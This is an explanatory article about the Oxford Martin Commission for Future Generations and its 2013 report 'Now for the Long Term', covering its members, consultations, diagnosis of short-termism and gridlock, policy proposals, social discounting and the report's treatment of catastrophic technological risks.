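# The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations and its 2013 report, "Now for the Long Term"

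## Who sat on the commission and how it worked

The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations was a panel of 19 public figures, among them a former president of Chile, a serving Chinese minister, the editor of the *Financial Times* and the economist Amartya Sen. For about a year it studied why governments and companies keep putting off dealing with problems they admit are serious. Pascal Lamy, who ran the World Trade Organization for most of that time, chaired the commission. Ian Goldin, director of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, was vice-chair.

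The commission published its report, *Now for the Long Term*, on 16 October 2013. The report surveys large trends such as ageing and urbanisation, looks at cases where countries did or did not manage to act together, and ends with recommendations to governments, companies and international bodies. The commission mostly looked decades ahead rather than centuries, despite the phrase "future generations" in its name. When the Oxford Martin School announced the project in *World leaders to tackle short-termism in global decision-making* (2012), Lamy spoke of what today's decisions would mean "for the coming decades".

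### Three terms

**Short-termism** means giving near-term results more weight in decisions than their later consequences justify. In October 2013, much of the US federal government closed after Congress failed to agree on a budget. The day after the commission reported, The Conversation blamed the shutdown on short-termism.

**Gridlock** is the commission's word for stalled national and international action on problems widely accepted as important. The Doha round, a set of WTO talks on lowering trade barriers, began in 2001 and was still unfinished in September 2012. That month, Lamy had to deny that the talks were over in the Oxford Martin School's *Is Doha dead?* (2012).

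**Global governance** covers the treaties, organisations and networks through which states and others handle shared problems without a world government. One example was Rio+20, the United Nations conference on sustainable development in June 2012. Nobody there could compel a government to act, so the outcome depended on what the governments attending would accept. The reviewer Michael Marien (2014) records in *Sixteen Worldviews* that the commission found the result disappointing.

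The executive summary of the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations' *Now for the Long Term* lumps short-termism and gridlock together as obstacles to dealing with the biggest problems. They are different faults, though they often occur together and the shutdown could serve as an example of either. A government with a secure majority can be short-termist without any deadlock, and far-sighted governments can still deadlock over who should pay.

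### The School and its founder

James Martin was a British-born computing consultant who wrote 104 books and made a fortune from writing, lecturing and advising companies. In June 2005 he gave Oxford £60 million, then about $100 million. Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised to solve humanity's biggest problems (Guinnessy, 2005, *Oxford tackles the future*). The university invested the money to yield about £3 million a year for research on subjects such as climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* calls his donation the largest in Oxford's history.

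The new institute opened as the James Martin 21st Century School and took its present name in 2010. It was a school only in a loose sense. Few if any students appear in these accounts, and at first it had no real central building. It funded teams of researchers from different departments to work on a common problem. In 2009 Martin offered another $50 million if others would match it, and 30 donors did, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School*. By the time of the commission, the School supported more than 30 teams and 300 scholars.

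Martin died in June 2013, four months before the report came out. The report's executive summary repeats his view that humanity is at a crossroads and that this century could be the best ever or the worst.

Goldin, the commission's vice-chair, was the School's founding director and held the post from September 2006 to September 2016. He came from the World Bank, where he was a vice-president. In May 2013, while the commission was still working on its own diagnosis, he published *Divided Nations*, a book on why global governance was failing. It argues that the institutions built after the Second World War cannot cope with climate change, finance, pandemics, migration or cyber-security.

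### What Lamy brought to the chair

Lamy had spent nearly three decades in the institutions that the commission wanted to change. He began as a French civil servant and became an adviser to Jacques Delors, who was then finance minister. From 1985 to 1994, while Delors was President of the European Commission, Lamy was his chief of staff and his G7 "sherpa", the official who prepares for a summit on a leader's behalf. He then helped to rescue the bank Crédit Lyonnais and later ran it until its privatisation in 1999. After that he spent five years as the European Union's trade commissioner. *Mr. Pascal Lamy*, from the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, describes this career and lists a 2004 book in which he argued for a different kind of global governance.

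Lamy led the WTO from September 2005 to August 2013, according to HEC Paris' *Pascal Lamy*. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a deal, and the Doha round of trade talks had been stuck for most of his time there. This gave him long, direct experience of gridlock. He was still in office when the commission first met and left about six weeks before the report appeared.

### The members

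The table gives the members' posts around the time of publication. It combines the list in the University of Oxford's *Combating 'short-termism' in modern politics* with the fuller titles in the Oxford Martin School's *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, a brochure published shortly afterwards.

| Background | Member | Post in October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Michelle Bachelet | Former President of Chile |
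| Government | Luiz Felipe Lampreia | Former foreign minister of Brazil |
| Government | Liu He | Minister, Office of the Central Leading Group on Financial and Economic Affairs, China |
| Government | Trevor Manuel | Minister and chair of the National Planning Commission, South Africa |
| Government | Nandan Nilekani | Chairman, Unique Identification Authority of India; former chief executive of Infosys |
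| International bodies | Pascal Lamy (chair) | Former Director-General, WTO |
| International bodies | Julia Marton-Lefèvre | Director-General, International Union for Conservation of Nature |
| International bodies | Jean-Claude Trichet | Former President, European Central Bank |
| Business | Roland Berger | Chairman, Roland Berger Strategy Consultants |
| Business | Mo Ibrahim | Chair of the board, Mo Ibrahim Foundation |
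| Media | Lionel Barber | Editor, *Financial Times* |
| Media | Arianna Huffington | President and editor-in-chief, Huffington Post Media Group |
| Media | Chris Patten | Chairman, BBC Trust; Chancellor, University of Oxford |
| Science | Peter Piot | Director, London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine; former head of UNAIDS |
| Science | Martin Rees | Fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge; former President, Royal Society |
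| Economics and public policy | Ian Goldin (vice-chair) | Director, Oxford Martin School; Professor of Globalisation and Development, Oxford |
| Economics and public policy | Kishore Mahbubani | Dean, Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, National University of Singapore |
| Economics and public policy | Amartya Sen | Professor of Economics and Philosophy, Harvard; Nobel laureate |
| Economics and public policy | Nicholas Stern | President, British Academy; Professor of Economics, London School of Economics |

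The grouping is rough, since Nilekani was known as a businessman before he ran India's identity-number scheme, and Trichet could also be counted among the economists. Several members also changed posts. Bachelet was running UN Women, the United Nations agency for women's rights, when the commission began, and was President of Chile again by the time the School printed its brochure.

The commission's members held power or had once held it, and they could get meetings with others in power, which helped the report get attention. Many of them had also run the institutions whose neglect of the future they were explaining. They came from every inhabited continent except Australia, but only three of the 19 were women, and a later complaint was that none was young. Three members (Patten, Rees and Stern) sat in the British House of Lords. *Protecting the interests of future generations*, a working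 paper on British institutions, mentions this when suggesting that the Lords could take on special responsibility for the future.

The original list of commissioners, from September 2012, had 20 names, one more than the list of October 2013. It included Robert Zoellick, who had just stepped down as President of the World Bank. He is not on the later list, and the university's notice gives no reason.

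### The remit and the first meeting

The commission's task was to recommend ways to bring longer-term thinking into decisions, so that crisis management would not crowd out everything else. Its subjects were population, economic reform, energy, science and technology, food and climate change. The Oxford Martin School promised a practical "must read" guide to long-term decisions by the second half of 2013.

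All the members served in a personal capacity, so ministers in office, such as Liu He and Manuel, could endorse a recommendation without committing the Chinese or South African government to it. But this also meant that no government or company had promised to act on any of the proposals when the report came out.

The members first met in Oxford on 3 September 2012. Natalie Day, then head of policy at the Oxford Martin School, described the meeting a month later in the School's *Leave the Short Term at the Door* (2012). Lamy and Goldin had sent the invitations, and some of Oxford's leading academics joined the discussion. The organisers wanted solutions and tried to stop people from going over familiar problems.

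On energy, the group expected nuclear power to remain important and discussed a global regulator that would license reactors and require common safety standards, much as happens with aircraft. On inequality, it discussed how to make taxation respectable again as a means to social justice. On climate, it talked about carbon pricing and research spending. On food, it considered how to grow more on land already in use, and it also talked about the rich world's consumption, which Day called increasingly unsustainable.

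Day also wrote that solutions to many global problems already existed, and that the commission wanted to understand why leaders did not act on them. It asked whether leaders just lacked imagination and courage, and whether urgent matters always had to come first. The commission thus started with questions about politics and institutions, and assumed that the technical answers were largely known.

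### The consultations

Over the following months the School held events for the project in Zurich, London, New Delhi and Beijing. In May 2013 Goldin and Day went to Washington for meetings at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and three think tanks: the Brookings Institution, the Center for Global Development and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In New York, Goldin sat on a United Nations panel about solidarity between generations, a subject the Secretary-General had made a priority after Rio+20.

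The Brussels workshop followed on 15 May at the European Commission. It was co-hosted by a group, chaired by Piot, that advised the European Commission on foresight, and Lamy attended. Participants discussed what blocks progress on long-term problems and what has helped in the past. They also considered possible action on jobs, climate change, business rules, non-communicable diseases (those that do not spread from person to person, such as diabetes and cancer) and cooperation between states.

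The Oxford Martin School named 15 of the people at the meeting. Eight worked for the European Commission, including the heads of its environment and research departments. Lamy was there with his chief of staff from the WTO, and the other five came from universities, a Finnish funding agency and the World Economic Forum. They were well informed and probably knew better than most how long-term policies fail inside a bureaucracy, but they were also much like the commissioners themselves. The School held public lectures during the American trip, but the meetings it described in detail were with officials and experts.

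### Drafting and publication

It is not clear who wrote the report. The Wellcome Collection's library record for *Now for the Long Term* (2013) lists the commission as the author, while the Oxford Martin School's own list of publications credits the School. Neither names a drafter. The School said that the commission drew on its members' expertise, on studies of best practice around the world and on the work of the School's 300 or so scholars. In its invitation to the launch, the School said the members had worked together for 11 months. Staff in Oxford probably did much of the writing, since the 19 members were busy and spread across several continents, but that is a guess.

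The launch took place on the morning of 16 October 2013 at the Institution of Civil Engineers in London, with a live webcast. Seven of the 19 members took part: Lamy, Goldin, Berger, Ibrahim, Marton-Lefèvre, Rees and Stern. Lamy told the audience that the report differed from others because it offered practical ways to break gridlock. According to the Oxford Martin School's account of the event, he said, "What's missing is not the knowledge, it's the action." Day had written something very similar after the first meeting. The year's work seems to have gone more into explaining the delay and designing remedies than into testing whether the knowledge was there.

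The School offered the report as a free download. Marien counts 85 pages and the library 84. The report has 551 references, a very large number for its length, and many are to recent publications from bodies such as the World Bank, the OECD, the World Health Organization and Lamy's own WTO.

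## Why the commission thought the future was neglected, and what it proposed

The commission starts its case with progress, noting that the average person is about eight times richer than a century ago and that nearly a billion people left extreme poverty in the two decades before the report. But the same growth has used up natural resources and tied countries together so closely that few can deal with the resulting problems alone. People also know far more than they once did about how they may harm future generations. Lamy and Goldin argued on launch day that this knowledge gives people alive today a special responsibility, because they may be among the last generations able to prevent lasting damage to the planet. According to Marien, the report calls this duty trusteeship, meaning that people should leave the world better than they find it.

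The commission first grouped its megatrends (large, slow changes that shape many others) under seven headings: demographics, mobility, society, geopolitics, sustainability, health and technology. Mobility includes migration and the growth of cities and the middle class. From these trends the commission derived five areas of challenge: society, resources, health, geopolitics and governance. For example, it expected two in three countries to be short of water by 2025, and up to two billion people to live in slums by 2030. Figures like these suggest that the problems are big. To explain why governments put them off, the commission looked at politics, business and culture.

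### Five obstacles

Many international institutions date from the 1940s, when there were about a quarter as many states. Countries that have since lost influence kept their privileges while dozens of new states joined the talks, so decisions became less representative and harder to reach. According to HuffPost's *Addressing the Global Governance Deficit*, an article from the commission's side, the countries with the most experts dominate when many committees meet at once, and most others have little say. In The Conversation's *Think long term to address world's biggest problems*, Ibrahim asked whether the UN Security Council was "just five silly guys, each waving a red card". Outdated institutions block action because states give little power to bodies they consider unfair or ineffective, and without power those bodies remain ineffective.

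Short political and business cycles are the second obstacle. A politician who imposes a burden now for a benefit in 20 years will probably have left office before the benefit arrives. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *‘Serious and urgent’ reform needed to overcome increasing business short-termism* repeats two of the report's figures. The leaders of more than 75% of European Union states had lost office since mid-2010, and the average time investors held a share on the New York Stock Exchange dropped from six years in 1975 to six months in 2010.

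Neither figure proves much. The European leaders lost office during a debt crisis, and voters may have been punishing them for the slump rather than for far-sighted policies. The average holding period can drop because a few very fast traders have joined the market, even if pension funds hold their shares as long as before.

The argument from incentives is better. In *Report calls on business to take responsibility and think long-term*, Goldin describes the pursuit of quarterly results as rational. Good figures please shareholders and the board, as well as politicians, because successful companies create jobs. The long term can therefore be neglected without anyone being foolish or wicked. The commission recognised exceptions, such as the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future.

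Falling trust and engagement also make it harder to win support for long-term policies, because people who distrust their leaders have little reason to make sacrifices now for a promised benefit later. The commission thought that the young in particular were losing interest in party politics, and it partly blamed changes in the media, including a fall in the number of independent journalists. Young people have the most years ahead of them, so when they stay away from politics, long-term policies lose the support of the voters with the largest personal stake in them.

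The fourth obstacle is growing complexity. In a closely connected world, trouble in one place can spread faster than governments can agree on a response. Causes are also harder to identify, which gives governments an excuse to wait for better evidence. The commission thought this a poor excuse, pointing out that people routinely insure themselves against personal risks that may never come about, yet governments cite uncertainty as a reason to delay action on climate change.

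In this part of the report the commission complains of "remarkably limited comprehension" of how large, urgent and connected the problems are. This seems to conflict with Lamy's remark at the launch that knowledge wasn't lacking. Perhaps he meant that experts know enough but can't get others to take it in. He also spoke of building a chain from knowledge to awareness to political energy to action, and if this reading is right, the chain often breaks between knowledge and awareness.

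Cultural bias is the vaguest of the five. The commission held that countries struggle to talk openly with one another and lack the common values needed for a shared ambition. It added that globalisation can amplify cultural differences and exclude important voices. The HuffPost article on global governance gives a more concrete version, a dispute over how to classify emerging economies. If they are rich countries with many poor people, they should accept the same duties as the rich world, but if they are poor countries with many rich people, they deserve more time. The article attributes ten years of stalled trade and climate talks to the failure to settle this. But the dispute seems to be at least as much about money as about culture.

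### Montreal, tobacco and Copenhagen

To learn how to overcome these obstacles, the commission looked at earlier attempts. Lamy said it had studied what had and had not worked over the previous 30 years, and he called this approach scientific rather than philosophical. Some of the cases are older, such as the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The commission credited the successes to factors such as crisis, shared interests, leadership, inclusion and partnerships. It blamed the failures on overuse of shared resources, a lack of vision across generations, missing global oversight, vested interests and lack of awareness.

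The commission's example of shared interests is the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the mid-1970s scientists realised that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could deplete it, as Parker and Young recount in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*. Governments signed the protocol in 1987 to phase the chemicals down, and it took effect in 1989. The commission concluded that countries will act together when they can all see that they gain.

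Ozone was an unusually easy case, though. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* points to clear stakes, substitutes that industry could make and a limited number of parties. Climate change is harder on all these counts. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave governments a reason to join beyond concern for the ozone layer. Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) examines Montreal, Kyoto and Copenhagen for lessons about treaty design. If design matters that much, negotiators can partly create a shared interest instead of waiting for one.

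The commission's example of leadership was the 2003 Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first global public health treaty. It gave much of the credit to Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway who then headed the World Health Organization, and argued that a determined leader can turn a shared interest into an agreement. The treaty is more impressive because the commission counted the big tobacco companies among the vested interests that hold up progress. But it also counted coal and oil interests, and no leader has achieved anything similar against them. One likely reason is that whole economies ran on fossil fuels, while very few depended on tobacco.

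In Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on terms to follow the Kyoto Protocol, whose emissions targets ran only to 2012. The commission saw this as a failure of vision, in which governments gave too little thought to the generations who would live with the results.

A rival explanation is that the delegates at Copenhagen could not agree on who should pay. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026), a review of 25 years of research, finds that scholars have moved away from treating climate policy as a problem of collective action, in which everyone gains from cuts but prefers that others make them. More of them now treat it as a conflict over who wins and who loses. On this view, a delegate who cared deeply about future generations might still have refused to sign. The review also partly supports the commission,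 because it finds that credible commitment is a persistent problem. A government can promise cuts for 2050 but can't easily bind its successors to make them.

A handful of chosen cases can support only weak general lessons. The commission knew how each case had ended when it picked its explanation, and with so many possible causes and so few cases, it is easy to find a cause for any outcome afterwards. To show that leadership or inclusion brings agreement, one would also have to check that the failures lacked them. Copenhagen doesn't fit that pattern well, because nearly every country took part and more than a hundred heads of state and government attended. The successes do show that states have managed to agree on slow, worldwide harms, even against rich opponents. They are enough to refute the claim that gridlock is inevitable, but a negotiator can't learn from them which factor matters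 most.

### The proposals

The commission offered 15 proposals as illustrations of the five principles it grouped them under. The table matches each proposal with the obstacle it seems best suited to remove. This matching is partly interpretation. The commission explains in its executive summary (reproduced by ICMICA, an international Catholic movement) that some proposals respond to the challenges rather than the obstacles.

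| Principle | Proposal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Creative coalitions | C20-C30-C40 climate coalition | Outdated institutions |
| Creative coalitions | Fit Cities | Growing complexity |
| Creative coalitions | CyberEx, a warning platform for cyber threats | Growing complexity |
| Innovative, open and reinvigorated institutions | Independent institutions with long horizons | Short cycles |
| Innovative, open and reinvigorated institutions | Sunset clauses | Outdated institutions |
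| Innovative, open and reinvigorated institutions | New forms of political participation | Falling trust |
| Innovative, open and reinvigorated institutions | Worldstat | Growing complexity |
| Innovative, open and reinvigorated institutions | Voluntary tax exchange | Outdated institutions |
| Revalue the future | Long-term focus for business | Short cycles |
| Revalue the future | Fairer discounting | Short cycles |
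| Revalue the future | Subsidy reform | Short cycles |
| Revalue the future | Long-term impact index | Short cycles |
| Invest in younger generations | Cash transfers | Falling engagement |
| Invest in younger generations | Youth guarantees | Falling engagement |
| Common platform of understanding | Shared global values | Cultural bias |

A creative coalition is a partnership of governments, companies, cities and others formed to act on one problem. The best-known proposal, C20-C30-C40, would bring together the G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities to work on climate change. According to the launch press release, which Duurzaam Ondernemen reprinted, members would set measurable targets in areas such as efficient buildings, cleaner vehicles and tracking emissions. The aim was to act without waiting for everyone to agree. The Oxford Martin School's *Taking action now, for the long term*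 (2014) argues that international negotiations too often fail, so it makes sense to work with those who can act outside them. Cities and companies can do that, but the G20 is a less obvious choice because it includes the United States, China and India, which were among the main parties to the dispute at Copenhagen.

Fit Cities would apply the same method to non-communicable diseases such as diabetes. No single measure is enough against them, so the commission wanted city and health authorities to work with food, drink and alcohol companies. Those companies can change what they sell, but some profit from the habits the network would try to change.

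Two of the institutional proposals are in tension. The commission wanted new bodies, independent but accountable, that could review long-term issues without pressure from daily politics and the 24-hour news cycle. It also wanted sunset clauses in publicly funded international institutions, so that each would close after a fixed time unless renewed. According to the HuffPost article, the number of such institutions has grown for over 60 years and not one has closed. That is an exaggeration, since the International Refugee Organization closed in 1952, but closures are rare.

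Under a sunset clause, an institution has to justify its survival, for instance by giving more say to China, India, Brazil, Nigeria or Indonesia. But states that can't agree on reform may not agree on renewal either, so a useful body could be shut down by the same gridlock the clause was meant to overcome.

Worldstat would be an international agency to check the quality of global statistics. HuffPost's *Time to Make The Numbers Count* explains that countries measure growth, disease, biodiversity and the like differently or not at all, and that household surveys in Africa had reportedly become scarcer. The United Nations would continue to set standards, while Worldstat would check how countries apply them, help countries collect better data and act against misuse. Swanson and Badiee's *You say you want a data revolution* quotes a definition from the report that also covers unofficial producers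 of influential data. Accounts of Worldstat's size differ widely. The HuffPost article suggests a budget on the scale of that of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, while The Conversation describes the set-up costs as fairly trivial and IIASA (2014) describes a virtual body.

Ideally, Worldstat would also supply data for the long-term impact index, which would rate how well leaders of countries, companies and international organisations deal with long-term problems. Goldin suggested starting with a small group and a few indicators, such as median household income, protection of biodiversity, open decision-making and carbon neutrality. A published score could give leaders credit now for results that arrive after they leave office, but only if voters or investors cared about the score, which is much less certain.

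Goldin described a separate "health assessment" for listed companies, which would look at factors such as how long investors hold their shares, how executives earn their bonuses and how much time the board spends on long-term strategy.

The tax exchange would address the mismatch between national tax laws and multinational companies. Companies would disclose their tax planning and transfer pricing (the prices that branches of one company charge each other, which can shift profits to low-tax countries). Governments would disclose the special deals they offer. The commission hoped that the habit of sharing information would later lead to treaties, but joining would be voluntary, and the companies and governments with the most to hide would have little reason to do so.

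Subsidy reform would end price-distorting support for fossil fuels and farming, and use the money to help the poor. Recipients will fight to keep their subsidies, which is a more obvious obstacle than any of the five in the commission's main list.

The proposals for the young are more conventional social policy. Conditional cash transfers pay poor families that meet requirements, often for schooling or health checks. The commission cited evidence from Brazil, Mexico and South Africa that cash transfers can reduce child poverty. Youth guarantees, modelled on programmes in countries such as Germany and Sweden, would offer work or training to everyone from about 15 to 29, because long unemployment early in life can do lasting damage. Both policies would help people who will be alive for decades. They might also give the young more reason to trust politics, though that link is weaker.

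Finally, the commission called for a new dialogue on shared global values that would build on the UN Charter. This proposal is the only one aimed directly at cultural bias, and the hardest to picture in practice.

### Discounting future generations

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than the same cost or benefit today. *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit, 1981) describes how most economists use discounting to judge large public projects. They consider a project worth doing if its discounted benefits exceed its discounted costs. The costs usually come first and the benefits much later, so a high discount rate can lead them to reject a project that would do a lot of good in a century.

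Economists often build the rate from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption, roughly what people can buy and use. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the rate at which well-being counts for less just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The product ηg is therefore the discount applied because future people are expected to be richer.

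Suppose, in an example that is not the commission's, that a policy today would prevent 1 million in damage 100 years from now, that η is 1 and that growth is 2% a year.

- If δ is 3%, r is 5%, and the damage counts as 1,000,000 / 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 7,600 today.
- If δ is 0, r is 2%, and the damage counts as 1,000,000 / 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 138,000 today.

Removing pure time preference makes the same damage count about 18 times as much. It still counts for only about a seventh of its face value, because people in 100 years would be about seven times richer.

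The commission objected to discounting people "simply because they are born tomorrow and not today". This is an objection to δ, and someone who accepts it completely can still discount a loss because it falls on richer people. Marien reports that the commission also wanted a lower discount rate overall, with more attention to risk and to the scale of possible damage. That requires a further argument about η or g, such as that growth might fail. If δ were 0 and consumption shrank by 1% a year, r would be −1%, and the million would count as about 2.7 million today, because the loss would fall on people poorer than those alive now.

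The main economic reply is based on how people behave. Kysar quotes the economist Robert Hahn, who says discount rates are needed because consumers would rather have a dollar's worth of goods now than next year. A related argument relies on investment. Kwak (2010) notes that $99 in an insured account at about 1% becomes $100 in a year, so $100 next year is worth about $99 now. Over a century, at a return of 5%, 7,600 invested today would grow to about a million, enough to compensate the victims in the example, so spending 138,000 to prevent the damage would look like a waste.

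Kysar answers the first argument that democratic governments have often acted to restrain consumers' impatience, and that this may matter even more when future generations are at stake. Also, a person who would rather have a holiday this year than next is choosing for their own life, and that choice is little evidence of how much a stranger's life in 2113 should count. So market data alone can't determine δ. A Cato Institute article from the winter of 2025–26 similarly argues that science and economics can estimate the harm from climate change, but that weighing it across generations is a matter for ethics.

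The investment argument is harder to dismiss, because money spent badly now leaves less for everyone later. But it assumes that someone actually sets the 7,600 aside, leaves it untouched for 100 years and then pays it to the people harmed. It also assumes that money can make up for what they lost.

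## New technologies and catastrophic risk in the report

Some of the largest harms that the commission feared could come from new technologies. Three terms for such dangers often get mixed up.

**Systemic risk** is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads through the whole. In 2008, losses on American mortgages spread from bank to bank and helped cause recessions in countries that had lent little to American home buyers.

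**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of an event that does severe harm worldwide, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people.

**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), a chapter in the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

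Systemic risk concerns how harm spreads, while catastrophic and existential risk concern how severe it is. A large asteroid could kill everyone without the damage spreading through any network. Humanity recovered from the 1918 pandemic, but by definition it could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

### What the commission said about technology

The commission expected the information revolution, part of its technology megatrend, to make the world faster and smarter. It saw the internet as the main force connecting countries, but thought the internet was also making inequality worse. It used energy as an example of how hard a technology can be to give up, because the world has built its power and transport systems around carbon fuels. According to Marien, the commission called technology a double-edged sword and the pace of change "an accelerating race into the unknown".

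The report discusses most of the specific dangers under other headings. Under geopolitics, the commission noted that violence had declined but that concern about cyber and biological warfare was growing. Under health, it expected new and returning infectious diseases as more people moved into slums. Under complexity, it warned that human activity was pushing the Earth towards tipping points, beyond which damage may speed up or become irreversible. The introduction also mentions that new technologies could have devastating results, through accident or deliberate use.

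The commission treated these dangers largely as consequences of a more crowded and connected world. It described growing systemic risks, many of them produced by success. If that is right, better cooperation and stronger institutions should help against all of them, and there is less need to single out any one technology.

The danger from technology got less attention at the launch. Marien's summary of the introduction gives three examples of the challenges ahead: the loss of natural resources, growing inequality and the misuse of new technologies. Lamy and Goldin gave almost the same list in their launch-day article, but with the growing burden of disease in place of technology. Their article mentions cyber threats only in discussing the proposals.

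CyberEx is the only one of the 15 proposals aimed at a dangerous technology. The one health proposal, Fit Cities, does not cover infectious diseases, although Piot, one of the commissioners, had helped to identify the Ebola virus in 1976. But the executive summary, as reproduced by ICMICA, lists repairing weak public health systems as a possible response to the challenges, and such repairs would also help in an epidemic.

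Neither the executive summary nor Marien's review mentions artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering or human extinction in connection with the commission. Both condense the 85-page report into a few pages, so they don't show how much space it gives to each topic.

### Cyber rules and CyberEx

The commission wanted states to keep developing rules for cybercrime and cyberwar, and advised them to build up their own cyber-security. CyberEx, a proposed data exchange, would give them better information. Brown (2013), who contributed to the report, explained the idea in *Nations can no longer afford to go it alone on cyber-security*. Governments and companies would share what they knew about attacks on their own systems, and those that wanted the data could fund the exchange. CyberEx would look for weaknesses in the global system, flag suspicious traffic and malicious software,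 and help members set technical standards. It would also help developing countries improve their defences, since criminals can operate from wherever protection is weakest.

Brown's main complaint was that decisions about cyber-security relied on bad evidence. A study published by the UK Cabinet Office estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. A later study for the Ministry of Defence put the figure closer to £12 billion and divided the losses very differently. A government relying on the wrong study could easily spend money protecting the wrong industries.

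The Kurzweil Library's *Break gridlock on global challenges or risk an unstable future, says report* (2013) repeats the promise that governments, companies and individuals would all benefit. But the members with the most useful information would often have the most reason to withhold it. A bank that reports a break-in may lose customers, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software may want to keep it secret and use it for spying.

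Brown's examples were also mostly ordinary crimes, such as the theft of £20,000 from a small bakery's bank account. Shared warnings could well reduce such thefts, but it is less clear that they would stop a hostile state that had prepared a single attack of a new kind on a power grid.

In November 2013 Brown wrote that talks with interested parties were only starting, and that nobody had yet worked out where or how to host the exchange. A year later, the Oxford Martin School's *How can political institutions safeguard for tomorrow, today?* (2014) named four proposals that the School was "initially" pursuing, which left room for others to follow. CyberEx was not one of the four, and there is no sign that anyone ever built it.

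The School's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies what good cyber-security looks like and how to measure it. The School also ran a joint programme with the World Economic Forum that brought together more than 150 experts to share research and responses to cyber risks, according to the Forum's *Businesses are building a global response to cybersecurity risks*. The programme is closer to CyberEx than the Centre is, but a group that shares research is not the early-warning platform that the commission proposed.

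International rules have also come slowly. A permanent United Nations body on cyber-security was due to hold its first official meeting in July 2026, nearly 13 years after the commission reported. Like the WTO under Lamy, it decides by consensus. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) predicts that the consensus rule will lead to weak agreements.

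### The nuclear treaties and the Y2K fault

The commission thought that a crisis often pushes governments to act, and three of its examples involve dangerous technology. The first is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during that crisis at between one in three and even. The second example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Together with international inspections, it is one of the two pillars of efforts to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios*.

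Both treaties show that bitter rivals can agree to limit a weapon. But nuclear weapons are easier to control than some newer threats, because they require uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare. Engineering a virus takes much more modest equipment. Waiting for a crisis is also a bad plan if the first disaster may be the last, which is why Beckstead and Ord argue that governments can't learn to manage existential risks by trial and error. The missile crisis was a lucky warning, because it frightened governments without killing millions of people.

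The third example is the network set up to deal with the Y2K fault. Many computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900 and failed. Little went wrong on the day, and Marien's summary describes the threat as overstated. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, said that millions of officials, managers and technicians had averted a crisis. The center had an obvious interest in saying so, but the lack of serious failures could be due to either successful prevention or an overstated threat.

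Y2K is the best of the three precedents for acting early, because people fixed the problem before any disaster. But it was unusually easy to plan for. Engineers knew the cause, the date and the repair, and the owner of a computer system had a direct interest in fixing it, none of which is true of an engineered pandemic.

### The Oxford researchers who put extreme risks first

While the commission was at work, the Oxford Martin School was also funding research on much more extreme dangers through the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which it supported from 2011 to 2015. The School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* describes a group that looked 30 to 50 years ahead and studied machine superintelligence in detail, as well as synthetic biology, surveillance and human enhancement. In 2014 one of its members, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published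 *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book on the risks of AI far more capable than people.

Bostrom also ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which wanted risks to human survival to get much more attention. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the institute had started with a small part of the gift that founded the School.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by seven researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, sets out the case for giving such risks priority. It covers four technologies:

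- Synthetic biology could let terrorists make diseases worse than smallpox.
- Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could let one country change the weather for everyone.
- Distributed manufacturing, such as advanced 3D printing, could get around controls on weapons.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and plan across all the areas that people can, could give one group decisive power or cause a disaster by accident.

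The researchers estimated what protection against such a catastrophe would be worth. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, all future output is worth 70 / 0.03, or a little over $2,300 trillion, which they rounded down to 2,000. They took a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century, or about 0.1% a year, and assumed that it would destroy a tenth of that value:

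$2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = $0.2 trillion, or $200 billion a year

The 10% estimate came from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were probably more worried than most people. If the true figure were 1%, the result would fall to $20 billion. Both sums are the value of removing the risk completely, which no programme could guarantee. The calculation uses an ordinary discount rate, so someone who rejects the commission's view of discounting could still accept it.

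It also leaves out most of what makes extinction different. The brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that some 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted about ten million years.

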